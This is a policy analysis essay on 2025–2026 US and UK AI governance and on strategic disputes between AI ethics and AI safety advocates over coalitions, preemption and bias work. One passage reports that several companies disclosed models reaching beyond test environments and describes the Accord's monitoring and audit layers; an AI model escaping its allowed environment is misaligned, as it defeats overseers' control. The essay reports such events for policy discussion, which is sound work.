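Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, so his criticism applied to the safety camp's justification as well as the ethics camp's. But the centre still had to test models for risks, with cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the main examples.

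The centre gained importance the following spring. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and called them a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The centre would examine risks from cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The government was therefore still working on the safety camp's subjects under a president who had come to office promising to repeal the rules on them.

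The safety tests survived in a form that outsiders can hardly check. The June order puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of a classified process for deciding which models are dangerous enough to be covered. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that when officials met the companies on 4 August to discuss the reviews, there was no plan to publish the details. Senate Democrats had asked for more openness the day before. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* describes bipartisan pressure for a public framework and a White House plan to include open-weight models, which anyone can download, once they reach the frontier. Safety researchers now have less information for judging the tests than Biden's published thresholds gave them.

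Efforts to reduce bias fared much worse, because the administration uses the word to mean political slant, as when a developer trains a model to give progressive answers. An order of July 2025 stops the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The December 2025 order on state laws, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a state forcing "ideological bias" into models. The AI Action Plan, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* traces to Trump's order of January 2025, strengthens security testing but directs the government's standards agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to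 AI risks.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation acknowledges that the security programme can help Black communities, since a cyberattack on a hospital harms everyone in it. But it cites tests by the standards agency in which many facial recognition programs wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, and says the withdrawal of guidance leaves such harms "without a federal check". This slightly overstates the problem, because the anti-discrimination statutes remain and agencies must still test AI they use for decisions that seriously affect people's rights. A rejected job applicant now has less official help in showing that a private company's software broke the law, though. Yvette Clarke, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, reintroduced a bill in December 2025 that would require companies to test for discriminatory effects.

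### Britain's institute

Britain made a similar choice under a left-leaning government. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, repeated in *UK AI Security Institute established* by the defence industry association ADS, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks.

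Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the institute had always had. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government had "explicitly cut out" bias and was leaving unaddressed harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. Both can be partly right, since an institute may have bias in its remit and do little about it. In that case, the ethics camp mainly lost a commitment rather than a working programme.

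The government argued in its defence that work on bias belonged elsewhere. Kyle's department was running a fairness innovation challenge, which funds ways of making AI systems fairer, according to his statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Separating the subjects is defensible because they need different specialists. But it works only if the body responsible for bias has comparable money and access to the companies, and a grant competition doesn't give the government a way to inspect unreleased models.

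The institute didn't drop present harms altogether. Kyle's letter to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025) lists fraud and child sexual abuse alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The legislative framework Trump published in March 2026 also covers children and creators. Both governments kept the harms they could describe as crime, national security or danger to children, and removed discrimination, so it is too broad to say that governments keep catastrophic risk and drop present harms.

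The British case also weakens the idea that a move to the right explains everything, because Labour had replaced the Conservatives seven months earlier. Pressure from the American right may have contributed. Kyle made the change less than four weeks after Trump took office and three days after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which reason mattered more.

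### The White House Accord

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

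*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and a board committee should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

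The Accord has no legal force. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported that critics attacked its lack of legal force. The text allows for later legislation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks congratulated the companies on accepting responsibility.

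The ethics camp had asked for independent audits and for accountability at the top of companies, and the Accord promises a version of both. But the auditor checks whether a company's own controls work, and the risks named are all security risks. The term "alignment" is vague enough that a company could add discrimination to its controls, but none of the four layers calls for that, or for any protection against job loss, invasion of privacy or sexual deepfakes. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, so a person harmed by a model would not necessarily learn of them. The Accord covers the safety camp's subjects, though none of the layers commits a company to hold back a model that fails.

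Biden had also relied on promises. In July 2023, before his order, he obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, which Harris described in London as "an initial step". They covered security and testing before release, and also research on avoiding harmful bias and protecting privacy. Four of the seven, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Accord three years later. Neither document was legally enforceable, so including bias again would have been little burden to these companies. But the president they signed with this time regarded much of the work on bias as ideology.

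## Broad movement, separate campaigns or expert advocacy: the strategic tradeoffs

Advocates who want more than voluntary promises from AI companies disagree about how to get it. Some want a single popular movement built on whatever worries people most. Others prefer separate groups that each speak for their own members, or quiet work by experts officials trust. The ethics camp must also decide whether to join the safety camp's campaigns or run its own with less money.

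### The case for a movement

For years the safety camp deliberately avoided the public. Its members feared that publicity would set off a race to superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on superintelligence partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. A Social Change Lab report, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, describes the resulting style of advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

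Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing half of Humans First, wanted to change this. The campaign group launched in March 2026 with separate coalitions for the left and right. He told Transformer that argument alone will never match the industry's money, and that safety advocates need to be "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He said Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. He expects the important protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these symptoms of a disease, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power.

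John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, would recruit the same people for a different reason. His main concern is extinction, and he thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to "run full speed ahead" towards people who worry about their children or a data centre near the school. Unlike McCoy's allies, who would be fighting the same opponent as the safety camp, these recruits would be helping it reach a goal they may not share.

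Turnout figures support both men's view that allies are needed. About 200 people came to the largest AI safety protest in American history, held in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Hundreds had gone to a planning meeting about a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of around 8,000. The message tests also found that people choose concerns about jobs and children over concerns about extinction. But almost two thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and concern about water doesn't commit them to any position on frontier models.

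### Leicht's objections and his alternative

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would do the safety camp more harm than good. People join movements for specific demands and treat a change in those demands as betrayal. But experts don't yet know which safety policies work, and the answer changes with the technology. A movement founded to demand a pause at GPT-4's level, or a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. Its members would also have no agreed measure of success, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

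He therefore expects more popular causes to take over the movement. Its members would arrive with worries about bias, inequality, the environment or big technology companies, which are easier issues to campaign on. Politicians could then satisfy them with a law that does little about catastrophe.

Leicht's point about outdated demands applies to laws as well as movements. The EU wrote the 10²⁵ threshold into its AI Act, and amending a statute takes longer than changing a movement's demands. Some demands, such as independent audits and an off-switch, stay relevant longer because they would make sense for almost any powerful system. Leicht describes capture as losing control of the movement, but a union or a civil rights group would see it as getting what it wanted.

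Leicht prefers several narrow organisations, each with a constituency it can credibly represent. His model is Encode, which combined its standing as a youth group with work on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Others could focus on AI and labour, or on artists and copyright. Such groups would be harder for popular causes to take over, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest.

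McCoy called this outlook "anti-politics", but Leicht's plan still needs constituencies and differs mainly in keeping them apart. It resembles the separate bills of 2025 and faces the same objection, that a group with a narrow cause may have no reason to help anyone else. Encode did help by co-sponsoring SB 1047, but it had started with a broader interest in AI than most unions or artists' groups have.

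### Why the ethics camp hesitates

The ethics camp has its own reasons to be wary of a joint movement, including the safety camp's greater funding. Catherine Bracy leads TechEquity, which heads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights, consumer and privacy groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she writes that progressive groups have less money than either the right or the AI safety groups, and that the safety groups seem to reserve their "harshest critiques" for progressives. A richer partner can pay for polls and advertisements, and so has more say in what the public hears. A civil rights organisation that joins such a partner's campaigns lends its reputation to a message it may not control. In 2023, Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* described researchers' concern that a "well-funded, well-connected group" was increasingly setting the terms of debate.

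Some safety advocates have the reverse worry. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complains that factions with "concerns smaller than human extinction" took over the name "AI safety" to borrow its scientists' authority.

The safety camp's funding advantage may soon grow. In the July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich as their employers go public, and many of them to spend money on safety politics. An ethics group that already resents the safety camp's resources would then have an ally whose money came from the companies the group wants to regulate.

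Müller and Spielkamp are more concerned about priorities. They accept that work on accountability and long-term research could in theory inform each other, but they think longtermists who reason by expected value cannot treat any present harm as comparably important, so "one framework is designed to override the other". An ally who reasons this way would give up a rule on hiring software whenever doing so slightly lowered the risk of extinction, even after sincerely supporting the rule for years. This is a good reason to be wary of strict longtermists. It applies less to safety advocates who argue from the lives of people already born, and least to those who think rights should not be traded for other benefits.

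Two offers in June 2026 made this fear more concrete. The first, Obernolte and Trahan's draft, offered audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws about AI development. It would also have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and to report incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A week later, Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reported that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, and federal age verification. The first offer was aimed at the safety camp and the second at parents and performers. Neither was reported to include a federal ban on algorithmic discrimination, although state laws on the subject were at risk.

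More than 100 groups rejected the draft in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter to congressional leaders. The groups included AI Now, Data & Society, TechEquity and the Service Employees International Union. They liked some of the frontier provisions but argued that Congress could pass them without the freeze. They also said that a freeze on "development" laws would affect civil rights. A company has to train a model differently to reliably stop it from describing how to make a bioweapon or from denying loans by race, so the company could claim that almost any state rule about a model's behaviour regulates development. Even a weak claim might discourage an attorney general with a small budget from suing.

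Other people on the left doubt that they need the safety camp. The technology and labour writer Brian Merchant argues in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that left-liberal criticism already accounts for much of the public's hostility to AI. He cites the actors' and screenwriters' strikes of 2023, successful campaigns against data centres, and state laws. Merchant also told Understanding AI that Bernie Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". An alliance could therefore lose some of its existing supporters.

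Bracy disagrees with her own side, arguing that people who call AI fake can't lead a campaign about its effects and that phrases like "algorithmic bias" mean little to most voters. She had never met 97% of the participants at the New Orleans meeting before, but found them "remarkably aligned" with her. She sees the Pro-Human declaration as a foundation for a movement that the left should champion, partly because Bannon's side is already building its own.

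### Breadth against precision

The campaign against data centres shows most clearly what a broad movement gives up, because it is very popular but only loosely connected to safety. Andy Masley worries about advanced AI but is best known for correcting claims about its water and energy use. He thinks the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety, though he says he is quite uncertain. Polls suggest that most opponents object to the buildings' local effects, and companies usually respond by building elsewhere. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked projects moved. Moratoria in many states at once would do more, but Masley thinks they would mostly affect centres that serve users. Perhaps a dozen sites train the frontier models, and he knows of no ban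 that has affected one.

Masley also fears that voters will reward the wrong politicians. He suspects they will consider a candidate who wants to ban data centres tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules on frontier models. A politician who has backed a moratorium may then feel no need to support a second AI law. This is the distraction argument with catastrophic risk as the neglected subject. The headline experiments are only limited evidence against it, because they measured readers' worry, not politicians' incentives. Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 fits Masley's theory, since he could point to other AI bills he had signed. But he signed a frontier law the following year, so he evidently still saw a need for one.

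Masley says he could be wrong if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed part of this in March 2026, in a bill to ban data centre construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". Residents would get an immediate halt, while unions, parents and safety advocates would gain leverage for their own demands. All of them can support the bill because "comprehensive" is so broad, but it is unclear which demands Congress would have to meet before building could resume. The organiser of the San Francisco protest was similarly vague when he asked companies to pause if everyone else did, without specifying how a pause would work. Vague demands help draw people to a protest, but somebody has to choose the details before a legislature can vote.

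### Numbers against credibility

Leicht also argues that a movement built with safety donors' money would make genuine public support look like astroturf, a paid campaign disguised as a grassroots one. Opponents did accuse Humans First of being astroturf. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called the group a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reported that the Center for AI Safety incubated the group and gave it a loan, which the group hadn't repaid by the summer.

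The people at Humans First events seem to have been genuine protesters. At a protest in New Jersey in July, the demonstrators who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name and had come to oppose a local data centre. But an official can still cite the loan to dismiss such a protest.

A second danger is that the public will judge careful experts by their angriest allies. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that people would demand a shutdown. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house. The suspect had written about existential risk and reportedly posted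 in the public forum of the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that organising gives angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism have produced little such violence. One arrest can't show whether organising makes violence more or less likely.

Leicht concedes that radical groups can help moderate ones if the public sees them as clearly separate. He thinks this is unlikely when they share funders.

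Credibility also depends on honesty about facts. Masley argues that the safety camp already asks people to believe something extreme, so it can't risk repeating claims about AI's water use that it knows are misleading. He says he knows of no safety group that does this. But a group that marches beside people who make such claims must either correct its allies in public or let the claims pass.

The legislative record doesn't clearly favour broad coalitions or expert advocacy. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite support from unions and film stars. A year later he signed SB 53, which followed advice from experts he had appointed but was much weaker. In Congress, populist anger and 17 Republican governors did more than expert opinion to bring about the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to drop the moratorium on state AI laws.

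### Bipartisan reach against equity demands

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* tells safety advocates to leave alone causes such as housing, immigration, feminism and the Middle East. Despite its title, the essay is mostly not about joint platforms. Its example is an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform, so people start to see the asteroid as one more political opinion. The essay accepts that licensing, treaties and controls on computing power are political and unavoidable.

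A law against sexual deepfakes isn't a second cause in this sense, because it would regulate the same companies and often the same models. Discrimination is harder to classify. It is just as much an AI issue, but the Trump administration treats concern about it as left-wing ideology, so a group that campaigns on it suffers the political damage the essay warns of.

The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue despite its universal message about saving the planet. The essay attributes this to fossil fuel companies, solutions that resembled what the left already wanted, and activists who took up other causes. The first two could have made the issue partisan without the third, and both have counterparts in AI. The example is therefore weak evidence that more discipline about staying on topic would keep AI safety bipartisan.

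From the left, Spitfire News makes the opposite complaint, that a bipartisan campaign hides what its partners want. Its reporter went to a Humans First town hall in Manhattan in March 2026, where the speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising and the audience seemed liberal. Joe Allen, the former correspondent for Bannon's show, who had helped to start the group, sat at the back. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance. Yet Humans First was supporting a Florida bill on children's chatbot accounts that would probably require people to prove their age, which could mean handing identity documents to private companies. The reporter's main objection is that left-wing members help to pass laws that the Trump administration or a governor like Ron DeSantis then enforces.

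This objection is strongest against laws that collect data on users or give officials wide discretion. It matters less for a law that lets the parents of an injured child sue, because they don't have to wait for a politician to act. It also applies to the safety camp's demands. If the federal government gains the power to block a dangerous model, the officials who use that power may share the president's view that work on bias is ideology.

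Humans First stayed bipartisan for only a few weeks. In April it became a purely conservative organisation chaired by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. She said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* that a joint organisation was a great idea in theory, but "in reality, it just wasn't going to work", because the two sides use different language and methods. In Transformer's view, conservative criticism of the group's funding also played a significant part. McCoy helped set up the left-wing half as a separate organisation and then left, while Allen quit because he disliked the split. Under Kremer, Humans First turned to data centres and planned rallies in at least 13 places for 18 July, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026).

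Joining a shared organisation requires more of people than supporting a shared demand. Kremer's members would have had to trust leaders who had voted for Kamala Harris, while the left and right wings of the campaign against the moratorium only had to want the same provision deleted. The Pro-Human declaration falls between the two, and kept its bipartisan support with a text that leaves out discrimination.

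Members of the safety camp also disagree about working with the left. A programmer worried about extinction complained to his readers that a London protest in February 2026, which PauseAI organised with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug, had a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood that he didn't want to support. In North Carolina, a super PAC led by Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee in a Democratic primary against a challenger endorsed by Sanders. Understanding AI reports both cases. Groups that oppose each other in elections can still work together on a bill, but they have less reason to expect favours from each other.

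### Speed against trust

Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years has reason to accept an imperfect law now. LawAI, the legal research institute, wants Congress to legislate "as soon as possible". It complains that the government recently had to improvise a heavy-handed response to one company's frontier model, using powers never designed for the purpose. A civil rights group might lose more from a bad law that lasts ten years than from waiting another session. A May letter published by Tech Oversight (2026) acknowledges the urgency but treats it as a reason not to let the industry lock in "a bad deal". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that in June, advocacy groups from Trahan's own state, including Common Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center, asked her to reconsider.

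Leicht thinks the safety camp gave up too much for its allies' trust. He liked the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which he believed offered real gains on safety. But leading safety groups rejected it outright, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the draft's safety provisions, including one that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the groups did this because they expected a better offer and had joined an alliance against preemption whose other members would never accept a trade for "narrow AI safety". He fears that politicians who care about frontier risks but disagree with unions on other subjects will now keep quiet.

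The best-known safety groups refused an offer of audits in exchange for giving up other groups' state laws, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety-side group, signed the letter with AI Now. Leicht counts the refusal as a cost, but it gave the ethics camp the assurance it wanted. It is better evidence of loyalty than the 2025 fight over the moratorium, because this time the safety camp had something to gain by accepting. However, if Leicht is right that the groups were partly waiting for a better offer, their refusal doesn't show what they would do if they got one. His essay may also add to the ethics camp's suspicion, because he warns that safety's champions could end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat" and wants separate groups that could work with politicians who oppose the usual advocates of regulation.

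A better offer did come. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government stop a release, which is close to what SB 1047 would have done. The draft would also override state AI laws. Two days later, ARI and its allies sent the Senate their minimum demands, including that states be allowed to go further than federal law. Trahan's later move from a three-year freeze to a federal floor suggests that waiting improved the terms. But no federal law has followed yet, and those who think the danger is near have more to lose from each month of waiting.

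### Rules that coalitions have proposed

Few advocates have written down general rules for working together. Most of the rules they have proposed appear in letters about a particular bill or agency.

| Rule | Proposed by | Has a coalition adopted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on minimum demands in advance | ARI and its allies | Yes, for a federal law on frontier AI |
| Refuse to trade one protection for others | Transparency International U.S.; Check My Ads and its co-signatories | Yes, but only for particular bills |
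| Deal with present harms first | Data & Society and its co-signatories | No; the September letter put frontier risks first |
| Stay out of unrelated causes and find champions in both parties | *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* | Partly, in the Pro-Human declaration |

The rule against trades has the clearest reasoning behind it. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress about a possible deal to pass their own bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in return for preemption. In the letter, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they called this "in no way a fair exchange". They argued partly from self-interest, since protection for reporting violations is worth much less if Congress has abolished the laws that companies might violate. Parents could reason similarly if a general rule on model testing would also protect their children, but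 performers who want control of their own voices have less to lose from such a trade.

The groups that opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft set the strictest condition, that Congress should leave state laws alone until it offers "far stronger protections than the state laws on each area it would erase". Because this applies to "each area", a strong federal frontier law could not make up for the loss of a state discrimination law. ARI and its allies set a slightly looser condition in September, opposing only the exchange of strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". But they also demanded that states keep the right to add rules, which would exclude most such exchanges. At least seven groups signed both letters, including Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI. AI Now and Data & Society signed only the first, and the Future of Life Institute only the second.

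The rule about present harms has fared worst. In Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), the ACLU, AI Now, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others told the Commerce Secretary that dealing with theoretical risks begins with addressing the ways AI already hurts people. They wanted the new AI Safety Institute to work on that basis, so they were setting a condition for cooperation, not refusing to cooperate. By September 2026, consumer and children's groups were signing a warning of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

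None of these letters requires a signatory to tell its partners about a private offer, or sets a penalty for accepting one. The coalitions have instead pressured legislators. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan, and Guardrails Action threatened candidates with organised opposition. This pressure may deter a politician from proposing a trade, but it gives a civil rights group no way to enforce its allies' commitments.
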